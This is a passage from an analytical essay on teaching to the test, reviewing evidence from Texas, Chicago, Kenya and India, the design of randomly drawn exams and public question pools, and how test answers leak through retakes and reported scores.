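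*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test well suited to checking them. NAEP reports no results for individual pupils or schools, so they have little to gain by preparing for it. Each pupil also answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than one pupil could get through.

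Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on NAEP by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Gains on the TAAS ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Fourth-grade math scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 over a slightly earlier period, more than in the country as a whole, but the TAAS gains were still larger.

The gap between white and black pupils' average scores also differed between the two tests. It was large and growing slightly on NAEP but shrinking on the TAAS, where by 1998 it was about half as large. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. The TAAS may also have been too easy to show how much better the strongest pupils were. But such a ceiling holds scores down, so it can't explain why TAAS scores rose so much faster.

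The TAAS had new questions each year, but Klein and colleagues note that successive versions looked much alike in question types, wording, graphics and content. Teachers could predict these features from the published tests without knowing the next year's questions.

In a separate part of the study, the researchers gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Individual pupils' scores on TAAS math and an open-ended math test had a correlation of 0.46. School averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores, because the luck of individual pupils cancels out. The school averages on the three other tests had correlations of between 0.71 and 0.88 with each other. But the school averages on TAAS math and the open-ended math test had a correlation of 0.02.

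TAAS scores could still help distinguish stronger pupils from weaker ones, but in this sample they couldn't do the same for schools, which the state used them to judge. Klein and colleagues warn that the 20 schools were not representative. With so few schools, chance could easily move a correlation of 0.02 to anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5, though that whole range is still below the correlations among the other tests.

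Klein and colleagues' paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted it with an earlier study, also from RAND, that had praised Texas for its gains on NAEP. The two studies conflict less than the headlines implied, because Texas pupils could have outperformed similar pupils elsewhere on NAEP even if the state's own test exaggerated their progress. Klein and colleagues accept that the state test and NAEP needn't cover exactly the same skills, but they doubt that reading and math could be so different in Texas.

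### Which questions improved in Chicago?

In 1996–97 Chicago attached heavy stakes to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test that its schools had used for years. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades now had to reach a minimum score in reading and math to move up a grade. The district also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national average in reading, and staff in those schools could lose their jobs.

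Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used pupils' records from before and after Chicago tied promotion and probation to the Iowa test. Compared with other large Midwestern cities, Chicago's scores on that test rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in math and 0.25 in reading. Pupils also took a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which did not count towards either decision. Scores on the state test were already rising before the policy and kept rising, but with no comparable jump. Once Jacob allowed for earlier trends and compared Chicago with other poor urban districts in Illinois, the policy's effect on the state test was slightly negative.

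The state test was an imperfect audit because it had once mattered more than the Iowa test. Newspapers ran long articles comparing schools' results on it, and in 1995 the state began using those results to place weak schools on a watch list. If teachers later switched to preparing pupils for the Iowa test, the loss of practice could have lowered state test scores and hidden some real learning.

Jacob also compared answers to individual questions across years in which pupils took an identical version of the Iowa test, adjusting for how hard each question was. The share of correct answers in math rose by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. It rose by 5.7 points on computation with fractions, but didn't rise on questions that asked for a strategy to solve a word problem. Reallocation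 would explain this pattern well, because the Iowa test emphasised basic skills more than the state test did, but so would the fact that computation is easier to teach.

In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but they improved more towards the end of the test, by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions compared with 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob takes this as a sign that pupils had stopped giving up. He calculates that random guessing could explain at most 10 to 15% of the gains.

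Pupils who concentrate harder because a test has stakes can score higher without reading any better, and this isn't gaming in the usual sense. A pupil who used to leave the last ten questions blank may have been able to answer several of them all along. In that case, the stakes made the test a better measure of reading, but comparing the new scores with earlier years' would overstate how much schools had improved.

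Teachers also changed who took the test and what pupils studied. More pupils entered special education, where their scores often didn't count, and schools held back more pupils in grades that the promotion rule didn't cover. Math and reading scores rose two to four times as fast as scores in science and social studies. The unrewarded subjects still improved, so schools don't seem to have sacrificed them outright, at least over the few years Jacob could follow.

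### Changing the answers

Some teachers in Chicago cheated. To find out how many, *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and then fell or rose unusually little the next, when pupils had typically moved to different classes. It also looked for suspicious patterns in the answers, such as many pupils in a weak class giving identical answers to a run of hard questions. Each sign has innocent explanations, but the two were almost unrelated in ordinary classes, so cheating was much more likely in classes that showed both.

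"Rotten Apples" (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, since the method missed most moderate cheating in simulations. When a simulated teacher corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected it only 4% of the time.

In 2002 the school district let the researchers check their method for detecting altered answers by retesting over 100 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the real test. The suspected classes had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the district average, but their gain was only 12.6 points on the retest. Classes with large gains and normal answer patterns had gained 20.6 points on the real test and 21.1 on the retest. This was good evidence that the teachers of those classes hadn't altered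 the answers, but it couldn't rule out coaching, which can raise scores on two similar tests.

Cheating also responded to incentives. After the new policies began, it became more common in low-scoring classes, but not in average or stronger ones. It was about 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers. It was about 50% more likely when teachers supervised their own pupils.

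Secrecy would have stopped only some of this cheating. Jacob and Levitt couldn't tell whether a teacher had taught the questions in advance, given out answers during the test or changed the answer sheets afterwards. Keeping the paper sealed until the morning of the test prevents the first, but someone has to watch the teacher to prevent the other two. Jacob cites an estimate from his work with Levitt, however, that the increase in cheating explains only an extremely small part of the rise in Chicago's scores.

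### Pupils near the pass mark

A department can also distort teaching through the way it combines scores. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and a teacher has three pupils, who would score 20, 48 and 85. The teacher has ten spare hours, and each hour with a pupil adds one point to that pupil's score. Two hours with the middle pupil will raise the pass rate from one in three to two in three. The other eight hours can't raise it further, no matter which pupils get them. If the department used the average score instead, an hour with any of the three would raise it by the same amount.

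In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied this incentive under Chicago's 1996 reform and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which from 2002 judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. After each reform, reading and math scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The standard differed between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whichever standard applied.

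Jacob's figures for the Chicago reform only partly support the idea that schools singled out particular pupils. Pupils who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below them. But the difference between schools was much larger, with pupils in weak schools gaining more than similar pupils in strong ones. This suggests that schools mostly changed how they taught everyone, and that singling out pupils played a smaller part.

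Where teachers did favour pupils near the pass mark, they didn't need to know anything about the questions. They would have had the same incentive if the test had been secret, comprehensive and perfectly accurate for every child. A defender of the game-theoretic reading might suggest drawing the pass mark at random after the test. That would remove the reason to favour those pupils, because with every mark from 1 to 100 equally likely, each extra point would raise any pupil's chance of passing by one percentage point. But the department could also make every pupil's points count equally by announcing that it will use the average score.

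### How much does predictability explain?

The best direct evidence on how predictable state tests were comes from Jennings and Bearak (2014), *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (NCLB is the No Child Left Behind Act). States publish *standards*, lists of what pupils in each grade should be able to do, and their tests are supposed to cover them. Jennings and Bearak matched test questions from New York, Massachusetts and Texas to these standards. The tests emphasised some standards year after year and consistently left out others, so a small number of standards accounted for a large share of the points. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years.

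We would expect this from the two-topic exam when students can tell that topic B will rarely come up. Suppose a course has ten standards, the test always covers the same five, and pupils have mastered 60% of the material in each standard. Teachers then move time from the untested standards to the tested ones, so mastery rises to 70% in those and falls to 50% in the rest. Scores rise by ten points, but pupils know no more overall than before. A test that drew its standards at random from all ten would show no gain on average.

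Jennings and Bearak's result can't be used to estimate how much of a state's rise in scores came about this way, because they compared questions with one another. A study of score inflation has to compare gains on the state test with those on an audit test. States may also test some standards every year because they are central to the subject, and a sensible teacher would spend more time on those even if there were no test. Jennings and Bearak take their result to suggest that teachers targeted predictable skills, which seems about right.

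In Chicago, pupils improved by 3.9 points on basic math questions. If they would have improved by 1.7 points on every type of math question without any special emphasis on basic skills, then that emphasis added the other 2.2 points, or a little over half the gain. This rough estimate is probably too high, because computation may respond faster than problem-solving to any increase in teaching. In reading, gains were spread evenly across types of question, so there is no similar difference to explain.

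Score gains could come from predicting a test's exact questions, its topics or its format. In Koretz and colleagues' district, the exact questions seem to have mattered little, since pupils did as well on the parallel form. Texas changed its questions every year, and scores still rose much faster on the state's own test than on NAEP. Knowing which topics would come up probably mattered more, judging by Jennings and Bearak's results and by the math questions in Chicago. But it can't easily explain the 15-point gap in math on the alternate test, which kept the topics and changed the format. We can't add these effects together, because a pupil who has only practised fractions as they appear on Test B may do badly both on another publisher's fraction questions and on open-ended ones.

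This evidence counts against the narrow game-theoretic reading, in which an examiner only has to hide the questions. It counts less against a broader reading, in which the examiner also has to make the format and wording unpredictable. Teachers exploited predictable format and wording just as they exploited predictable topics, so coaching would have been much harder if the examiner had varied them too. But varying them changes the rule, and some of the improvement would come from testing more of the subject, which would help even if the examiner announced exactly what kinds of question to expect.

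Teachers in all of these places knew what counted, so these studies don't test the strongest claim of Goodhart's law as a general principle, that measures fail even when no one responds to them. They do suggest that when people respond, much of the damage can come through features of the test that were never secret.

Brookings' *Teaching to the Test: Hype or Reality?* argues that teachers' responses are relatively small and that concern about teaching to the test should mostly be limited to states with poor tests. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the large jumps in Texas and Chicago, although schools there faced stronger pressure than a modest bonus creates. The second is more plausible, and two experiments on teachers' pay provide evidence about it.

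### Paying teachers in Kenya and India

Chicago introduced its policy everywhere at once, so Jacob had to infer what would have happened without it. An experiment can assign schools to a policy at random, so that the schools with the policy and those without it are otherwise alike on average.

In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer report on 100 primary schools in rural Kenya. In half of them, chosen at random, teachers could win prizes if their school's scores on the district's exams were among the highest or most improved. The programme gave absent pupils very low scores so that teachers wouldn't encourage weak pupils to stay at home. More pupils sat the exams and scores on them rose, but scores on exams not linked to the prizes didn't. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. The gains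 didn't last after the programme ended.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found almost the opposite in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They compared 200 government primary schools where teachers could earn bonuses with 100 where they couldn't. The bonuses averaged about 3% of a year's pay and rose with the improvement in pupils' math and language scores. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in math and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead in science and social studies, which didn't count toward the bonuses.

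The Indian tests had mechanical questions, which looked like the textbook exercises, and conceptual questions, which asked for the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form, like the physics instructor's question about drugs. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both. Memorising or coaching explains these gains less easily than the Kenyan ones, but the conceptual questions were part of the rewarded test, so they were not an independent check. The science and social studies results come closer to one. Pupils may have done better in those subjects partly because they could read the questions better, but better reading would also be a real gain.

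Several differences could explain the contrast. Kenyan teachers worked towards an existing exam, which the district set for its own purposes and whose style they knew. In India, the researchers designed the tests with coaching in mind, and an outside organisation administered them. The rewards also differed. A Kenyan school had to beat other schools to win anything, so teachers in a school that was far behind could reasonably ignore the prize. An Indian teacher earned more for each further point of improvement, once pupils had improved by a small minimum. Group rewards are unlikely to be the main reason, because half of the Indian bonus schools also used them, and in the first year they worked as well as individual bonuses.

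Teachers in India also responded differently to the incentive. Their absence didn't fall either, but those in the bonus schools more often reported giving extra classes, homework and practice tests, and paying attention to weaker children. On Koretz's list, most of that is teaching more or working harder. Where many pupils are far behind and ordinary teaching often doesn't happen, an extra hour of it may be the easiest way to raise scores. If so, even a teacher who cares only about the bonus will teach. In a school that already teaches full days, practice papers may be an easier way to gain the next few points.

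## Can a test be made safe to teach to?

Driving instructors teach to the test, and hardly anyone minds, because the test requires candidates to drive. Some writers think school exams should work the same way. They blame the test if pupils can drill for it without learning the subject, and they want whoever set it to change it until learning the subject is the best way to prepare.

An essay in Inside Higher Ed argues that bad tests are no reason to give up testing, and that teaching to the test is good if the test is the right one. The forum post *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"* answers every complaint that a test doesn't do X by proposing to make the test do X. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, would rename "teaching to the test" as "not testing for the outcomes you want". He considers it a pure case of Goodhart's law, and thinks people could do better at it by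 taking the law seriously.

These writers have different faults in mind, though. The post is mostly about the draw. The department in its example wants children to know the multiplication table but keeps asking about the same two products. Davies is concerned with the rule. A department that wants children to know when to multiply, but asks them only for products, can draw new products every year and still not test what it wants them to know.

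### Drawing questions from the whole course

A commenter on the post suggests that people usually mean something more specific by the phrase, and quotes *How Children Fail* by the American teacher John Holt. In the case they discuss, the examiners always choose 8 questions from the same 15 topics, and the teacher has noticed. The post's author replies that the examiners should choose from every topic in the curriculum.

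Suppose the course has 100 topics. A student who learns the 15 predictable ones gets full marks for knowing 15% of the course. If the examiner instead draws 10 topics at random from all 100, that student can expect 1.5 marks out of 10. In general, if a student knows K of the N topics and the exam covers n of them, the score has

mean = n × K/N

variance = n × (K/N) × (1 − K/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The random draw removes the shortcut, but it also makes marks depend partly on luck. A student who knows 60 topics can expect 6 marks out of 10, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the pass mark is 5, this student fails 15% of the time. A weaker student who knows 50 topics and gets a separate draw will outscore the stronger one 24% of the time.

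A longer exam reduces the luck. For the student who knows 60 topics, the figures are:

| Topics on the exam | Expected score | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 60% | 15 |
| **20** | 60% | 10 |
| **40** | 60% | 6 |
| **100** | 60% | 0 |

Halving the standard deviation of the ten-topic exam takes about 31 topics, so an examiner who wants precision soon runs out of afternoon.

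Testing more pupils can't make up for a short exam if they all sit the same paper. Suppose every pupil in a school knows the same 60 topics, the ones the school taught. They will all get the same score, so the school's average will vary as much as a single pupil's score, whether the school has 30 pupils or 300. If each of 30 pupils gets a separate draw of ten topics, the standard deviation of the average falls from 15 points to under 3. The federal test that researchers used to check the gains in Texas also gives different pupils different questions. Using different questions works well for judging schools, but it is less fair for comparing two pupils, since one may have had the easier paper.

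A *stratified* draw takes a fixed number of questions from each part of the course. Suppose the 100 topics form ten units of ten, and the examiner draws one topic from each unit. How much this helps depends on which 60 topics the student knows.

| Topics the student knows | Standard deviation, simple draw | Standard deviation, stratified draw |
|---|---|---|
| **Six in every unit** | 1.48 | 1.55 |
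| **All of four units, half of another four, none of two** | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| **All of six units, none of four** | 1.48 | 0 |

Students mostly learn a course unit by unit, so a stratified draw should usually help, but it doesn't help a student whose gaps are spread evenly.

The forum post proposes setting a fixed number of problems from each level of difficulty. If the department drew two products at random from the table up to 10 × 10, both would be multiplications by one about once in 29 years, and people would complain that that year's pupils had an easy test. If the department removed multiplication by one, teachers would eventually notice and stop teaching it. The post therefore sorts the products into trivial, easy, medium and hard, and sets one trivial problem, one easy, two medium and two hard.

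By the post's definitions, the table has 19 trivial products, 33 easy, 32 medium and 16 hard. Each hard product has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing and each easy one has a 1 in 33 chance, so a teacher short of time will drill the hard ones. That may be sensible, since children find them hardest. But the teacher is now responding to the weights, which the department has to choose deliberately.

The weights can also restore part of the shortcut. For Holt's exam, the post's author suggests the examiners could draw five questions from the important topics and three from the rest. If 15 topics are important and 85 are not, a student who learns only the 15 will get at least five marks out of eight. That is enough to pass in many courses, so the student can still ignore the other 85 topics.

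Someone also has to write the list of topics. In the same discussion, the post's author describes trying to map elementary math and finding it much more complicated than expected. "Addition" split into sums up to ten, sums that cross ten, sums of any length and several general principles. If an examiner lists addition as six topics and geometry as one, a random draw will set six times as many questions on addition as on geometry. "A random sample of the curriculum" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how finely to divide each subject. That decision is part of the rule, and keeping the draw secret will not correct it.

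### Teaching the items or the curriculum

In ASCD's *Teaching to the Test*, the American testing specialist James Popham distinguishes *item-teaching*, which aims at the test questions themselves or close copies, from *curriculum-teaching*, which aims at the knowledge or skills the questions represent. In one of his examples, a practice question differs from the real one only in the kind of fruit and the sex of the person eating it. Popham calls this a clone item because both questions require exactly the same thinking from pupils.

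The distinction matters because a department sets a sum about pears to infer how well a child would do on all the other sums it had no time to ask. Curriculum-teaching improves performance on those sums too, so the inference still holds. Item-teaching improves only the sampled answers, so a correct answer shows only that the child knows that answer.

New questions may not be enough if they are clone items. If an examiner changes only the fruit in a question each year, a teacher who drills last year's version has prepared pupils for this year's. In the urban district that Koretz and colleagues studied, pupils did as well in math on a parallel form of their test as on the test itself, but much worse when the format changed. Drawing questions at random prevents item-teaching only to the extent that the questions differ in what pupils have to do.

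The Carnegie Foundation's *Teaching to the Test* describes a continuum that runs from planning lessons around the state's objectives, without regard to any test, to drilling pupils on the actual questions. Arguments about teaching to the test often go wrong because people have different ends of this continuum in mind. Reading Rockets recounts that when the education reporter Jay Mathews defended the practice as simply matching lessons to the state's standards, teachers rushed to tell him that they were worried about something else. In a different article also titled *Teaching to the Test*, Popham recommends that educators drop the expression and say whether they mean teaching to a specific test's items or to the curricular aim behind them.

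In the multiplication example, a teacher who drills all hundred products is teaching every possible test item and also the whole table, so the two ends of the continuum are the same. If the goal is for students to know the table, the department can publish every question it might ask without harm.

### Publishing every question

All the questions and answers for two American exams are public. One is the oral civics test for immigrants applying to become US citizens. In the current version, an officer of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) asks up to 20 questions from a public list of 128, and applicants need 12 correct answers to pass (USCIS, *128 Civics Questions and Answers (2025 version)*, 2025). Applicants who are at least 65 and have been permanent residents for at least 20 years can study a shorter list of 20 questions, and have to answer six of ten correctly.

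USCIS made its civics test longer in 2025. In the previous version, officers asked ten questions from a list of 100, and applicants had to answer six correctly to pass, according to a USCIS policy alert. The new version applies to people who filed their applications on or after October 20, 2025, according to USCIS's *Notice of Implementation of 2025 Naturalization Civics Test* (2025).

Both versions require 60% correct answers, but luck matters less on the longer test. If the officer picks questions at random, an applicant who has memorised half the list would have passed the old test 37% of the time and will pass the new one about 23% of the time. The chance of passing rises from 93% to about 97% for an applicant who has memorised three-quarters. An applicant has to know 120 of the 128 answers to be certain of passing the new test.

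The change therefore makes the test better at distinguishing applicants who have memorised more of the list, but it doesn't address the complaint that they can pass by memorising. NOTUS reported that Joseph Edlow, the director of USCIS, had told the New York Times that the earlier test was "very easy to kind of memorize" and didn't meet the spirit of the law. The complaint dates back to at least 2008, when the agency redesigned the test and MPR News' *Revamped citizenship test focuses more on concepts* (2008) quoted an assurance that people wouldn't just memorise it and forget it five minutes later. In a pilot, about 92% of participants passed at the first attempt, compared with 85% on the previous version.

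Whether memorising is a problem depends on what the test is for. If the aim is for new citizens to know 128 facts, such as the name of the president and the date of the Declaration of Independence, an applicant who memorises the list has achieved it. But some of the questions are weak proxies if the aim is for citizens to understand how their government works. One question is why the United States entered the Korean War, and another is why it entered the Vietnam War. The listed answer to both is "to stop the spread of communism", a phrase an applicant can learn without knowing what communism is. Many other questions require just one item from a long list, such as a single power of Congress. The agency also encourages applicants to use the answers it provides, even though it knows that others may be correct.

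If officers asked unpublished questions about the same topics, reciting the list would no longer be enough. But applicants would have to guess how much history the government expects them to know, and those who could pay for a good course would guess better. Edlow would prefer a standardised test that applicants take at a testing centre, according to Axios' *Trump's team plans harder test for U.S. citizenship* (2025). The government plans to propose further rules in December 2026, and Financial Express' *A new civics test?* reports that the rules may let outside organisations run the exam. Changing where the exam is held or who runs it would not change what a correct answer shows.

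### Radio licences

The written exam for American amateur radio operators draws its questions from a larger public pool. Federal rules require each pool to contain at least ten times as many questions as one exam, and require the organisations that run the exams to publish the pool before using it. NCVEC, the body that maintains the pools, releases the exact questions with four possible answers each and marks the correct one, according to its *Amateur Question Pools*. It normally does this six months before a pool takes effect, and revises each pool every four years.

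The question pool for the entry-level Technician licence has 409 questions and came into use on July 1, 2026. The committee added 27 questions, removed 30 and modified about 155, according to *New Technician Class Question Pool Released* (2025) from ARRL, the national association for amateur radio. The exam has 35 questions, and candidates must answer 26 correctly to pass (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication § 47.97.503 Element standards*). For the most advanced licence, they must answer 37 of 50 correctly.

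The Technician exam uses a stratified draw. Ham Radio School's *Dissecting Your Technician Exam 2026-2030* explains that the pool has 35 groups of 10 to 14 questions, and that examiners in practice take one question at random from each group. This keeps the papers similar in difficulty and coverage, but it also lets candidates work out which topics they can safely skip. Eight of the groups cover electrical and electronic topics. A candidate who knows nothing about those and everything about the rest is certain to get 27 marks and pass. With a simple draw of 35 questions from the whole pool, the same candidate would pass only about three times in four, without guessing. That risk of failing would give candidates a reason to learn a little electronics, and stratifying removes it. Ham Radio School itself tells readers who dislike math not to worry, since at most one question will be about decibels.

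An examiner could stop this by requiring a minimum score in each subject. This changes the rule, as the weights in the multiplication test do, and the examiner can announce the change.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the exam to prove that a candidate has the "operational and technical qualifications" for the duties of a licensed operator. For some questions, memorising the answer is enough. An operator has to know which frequencies the licence covers, and someone who learned the limits from the published question pool knows them as well as someone who learned them from the regulations. But a candidate who has memorised the answer to a unit-conversion question may be unable to convert any other number.

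Whether candidates memorise or learn depends partly on the size of the question pool. Suppose it takes two minutes to memorise a question and an hour to understand a topic well enough to answer any question about it. With 12 questions on the topic, memorising takes 24 minutes and is the quicker way to pass. With 40 questions it would take 80 minutes, so even a candidate who cares only about the licence would save time by understanding the topic. Ham Radio School recommends learning the material anyway, because it says the exam is very easy for anyone who understands the reasoning behind the answers.

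In a subject where a computer can generate questions, the pool can be too large to memorise. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, so a department could publish them all with the answers and pupils would still find it easier to learn long multiplication. The department would only need to keep secret which questions it had picked for the exam. But the method fails if pupils can answer questions with different numbers without having the skill, and it is much harder to generate 810,000 different questions about the causes of a war.

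### Tests that ask for the skill itself

In "A Systems Approach to Educational Testing" (1989), the education researchers John Frederiksen and Allan Collins proposed judging a test partly by its effect on teaching. They called a test *systemically valid* if it leads schools to change what and how they teach in ways that develop the skills the test is meant to measure. A test can be accurate when researchers first try it out but fail this standard once teachers have adapted to it.

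Frederiksen and Collins recommended direct tests, in which pupils perform the skill itself. To test writing, an examiner would have pupils write something instead of choosing the correct verb from four options. They also wanted transparent marking, where teachers and pupils know the criteria and see examples of marked work so that they can learn to judge their own.

To make a test safe to teach to, the examiner publishes more of the rule than usual, on the theory that people who aim at a good rule will improve at what the test is meant to measure. This is nearly the opposite of hiding the test, although, as with the fair draw, the examiner can publish the criteria for a good essay and still keep the title secret.

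But direct tasks take time, so fewer fit into an exam. In two hours, a pupil might answer 60 short questions or write two essays. For the student who knows 60 topics out of 100, the standard deviation of the score is about 4 percentage points with 60 questions and 34 with two, if each answer is either right or wrong. Essays earn partial marks, so the real difference is smaller, but a pupil who gets two unfamiliar topics has little chance to recover. An examiner who wants to test the right skill may therefore have to accept a much less precise score.

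Pupils can also learn a formula for essays. If the published criteria give marks for a counterargument, pupils will learn to include one whether or not it fits the essay. Markers can check whether it fits, but this takes more judgement, so two markers are more likely to disagree.

### Paying by rank

Departments that reward improvement need to compare this year's scores with last year's, so test makers keep the content and format similar from year to year and often repeat some questions. This similarity also makes coaching worthwhile, as it did in Texas. In "Pay for Percentile" (2012), the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed rewarding teachers by rank, so that scores from different years would no longer have to be comparable.

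Their scheme compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started the year at the same level. Suppose five pupils in five schools had the same score last year, and now score 31, 35, 38, 44 and 52 on a new test. The pupil with 44 beat three of the other four, which counts as 75%. The department bases a teacher's bonus on the average of these percentages across the class. If the test had been easier and all five had scored 20 points more, the ranks would be the same. The examiners can therefore change the questions, the difficulty and the format every year.

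Unlike the pass mark in Chicago, ranking also gives teachers a reason to help every pupil, since even a very weak pupil can move up among equally weak ones. Schools that are far behind have less reason to give up than those in the Kenyan experiment, because their pupils compete against others with the same starting point.

A teacher can rise in the ranking only if another falls. If all teachers spend a month on exam technique and it works equally well for all of them, nobody's bonus changes and every pupil loses a month of lessons. Each teacher still has a reason to do it, because anyone who stops while the others continue will drop. Changing the test every year weakens that reason by making old practice papers less useful, but doesn't eliminate it, since some techniques, such as pacing, work on almost any timed exam.

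The average rank in the country is the same every year, so the scheme can't show the department whether pupils in general are learning more. The department needs an audit test for that, one that stays similar from year to year. Ranking also doesn't fix a poor choice of content. If every year's test leaves out spoken language, teachers can compete hard and honestly without any pupil learning to hold a conversation.

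### What pupils can't show on paper

One commenter on the forum post took music and Spanish classes at school, and asks how anyone would test whether the pupils had learned to make music or hold a conversation. The traditional method is for a skilled examiner to spend time with each pupil. The commenter thinks schools avoid this because it costs too much and two examiners may not agree. The commenter says teamwork, cooking and resolving conflicts are also hard to test. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve the problem in these cases, because the test measures a proxy for the skill. A secret written music test still measures how well pupils read notation rather than whether they can make music.

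Varying a test's format works partly through secrecy. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a question for third-graders that showed three ice cream cones and asked them to circle one-third of the cones. A pupil who has practised this type of question might learn to circle one object whenever the word "third" appears, and would then go wrong with six cones. That trick would fail if the number of cones were a surprise each year. A question that could use any number of cones would also work if the department announced it in advance, since a pupil who can find a third of any number of cones has learned what a third is.

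Whether a test is safe to teach to also depends on who writes it. In the exchange about Holt, the post's author concludes that the teachers were preparing the exam themselves, and so indirectly grading their own work, and proposes independent testing. Part of the problem is secrecy, since the teachers know the questions in advance, and an outside examiner would solve that part. But a teacher who controls the exam can also make it easy, and pupils will then pass even if they have never seen the questions.

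Even a well-sampled test can push people into work that does them little good. One commenter spent a long time preparing for the SAT, the American college admissions test, and gained about 200 points. The only trick they found was in the vocabulary section, which drew on a short list of words. In math, their accuracy rose from about 90% to 97%. The improvement was real, but they didn't care about it because the material was three years behind what they already knew.

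Time limits show how cost changes what a test measures. Another commenter argues that many schools give extra time to pupils with a diagnosed learning disability, which suggests the schools don't consider speed part of the subject. Yet they time everyone else, mainly because it is expensive to keep a room and a supervisor for twice as long. Someone replies that slow pupils may also be more likely to forget the material or have trouble using it. If so, speed is some evidence of how well pupils have learned the material, though weaker evidence for pupils whose disability explains why they are slow.

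The commenter who objected to time limits also asks what benefit would justify the extra expense of a better test. The post's author, who has taught in several schools, answers that it would let parents compare schools. They know of one school that gives every pupil good grades and teaches badly, but the author has no proof to show parents. Without a common test, parents choose by each school's own grades and marketing, which are also proxies and which the school controls.

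## How long does a test stay secret?

The fair draw in the two-topic exam works because the paper is new and won't be used again. A matrix game is also played only once. But most examiners reuse questions, because good ones are expensive to write and comparing one year with another requires repeating some of them.

Each use makes a test less secret. People who take it remember questions and pass them on, and every published score reveals a little about the hidden answers. An examiner can therefore rely on secrecy only for a limited time, which depends on how she uses the test.

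### What test-takers remember

If an examiner draws 20 questions at random from a bank of 200 for each candidate, and each candidate later adds five remembered questions to a shared archive, then each contribution covers a random 2.5% of the bank. After m candidates, the share still missing from the archive is 0.975 to the power m. The archive holds half the bank after 28 candidates and 90% after 91. With a bank of 400 questions, it takes 184 candidates to reach 90%, so doubling the bank only roughly doubles the time it lasts.

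Students who can retake a test can learn its questions without an archive. In *Optimizing Question Bank Size to Influence “Gaming the System” Behavior*, Qian, Wittie and colleagues (2026) studied a computer science course in which students could retake short quizzes as often as they needed. Each attempt drew questions at random from a bank of up to 30. The data covered 6,625 attempts by 106 students over six semesters. The researchers classed students who made many quick attempts as gamers and everyone else, including an in-between group, as non-gamers.

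They then modelled what a student achieves as

achievement = S^α × (1/N)^β × I^(1 − α − β)

where S is the time the student spends, N is the number of questions in the bank and I is the instructor's effort in preparing it. For a given S and I, achievement falls as N grows, because remembered questions come up less often. Each student weighs achievement against free time. Qian and colleagues estimated the exponents from records of who passed, but they had to assume the preferences, giving achievement a weight of 0.25 for gamers and 0.5 for non-gamers.

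In the model, both kinds of student spend more time on the quizzes as the bank grows. The increase is steep for small banks and has almost stopped by 40 to 60 questions. Qian and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 questions per topic, and their clearest example of a topic that needed more questions had only four.

This is a prediction, since nobody tested it by enlarging the banks. It also depends heavily on the assumption that students who find passing harder will put in more time rather than accept a worse result. Under a weaker version of that assumption, predicted effort dropped and bank size mattered much less. Effort is measured as the total time a student spends on attempts, so a student who games the test by memorising 20 questions instead of four counts as working harder.

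The model also leaves out students who help each other. If each attempt shows one question from a bank of 20, a student working alone needs about 72 attempts on average to see them all, which may be enough to discourage an impatient student. In a class of 25 that shares what it has seen, each student needs only about three attempts, so the bank won't stay secret.

### What a score gives away

Even if nobody remembers or copies a question, the answers can leak through the scores. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. Entrants submit a full sheet of answers and learn only the percentage they got right. Someone who guesses every answer will score 50% on average, with a standard error of

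√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points. The best of 100 independent guesses will be about 2.5 standard errors above average, at 54%. The entrant has learned nothing, and would be back at 50% on a new set of questions.

An honest researcher who tries 100 worthless versions of a program on the same hidden questions and reports the best one will also report about 54%. That score comes from the same luck that put some candidates at the top of the employer's list.

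An entrant who wants to exploit the scores can do much better. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack. The entrant submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept sheets match the hidden answers about 51.3% of the time on average here. One such sheet is nearly useless, but the errors of many sheets partly cancel in the vote.

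| Random sheets submitted | Score of the best sheet | Score of the majority vote | Expected score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| **100** | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| **1,000** | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| **10,000** | 56% | 96% | 50% |

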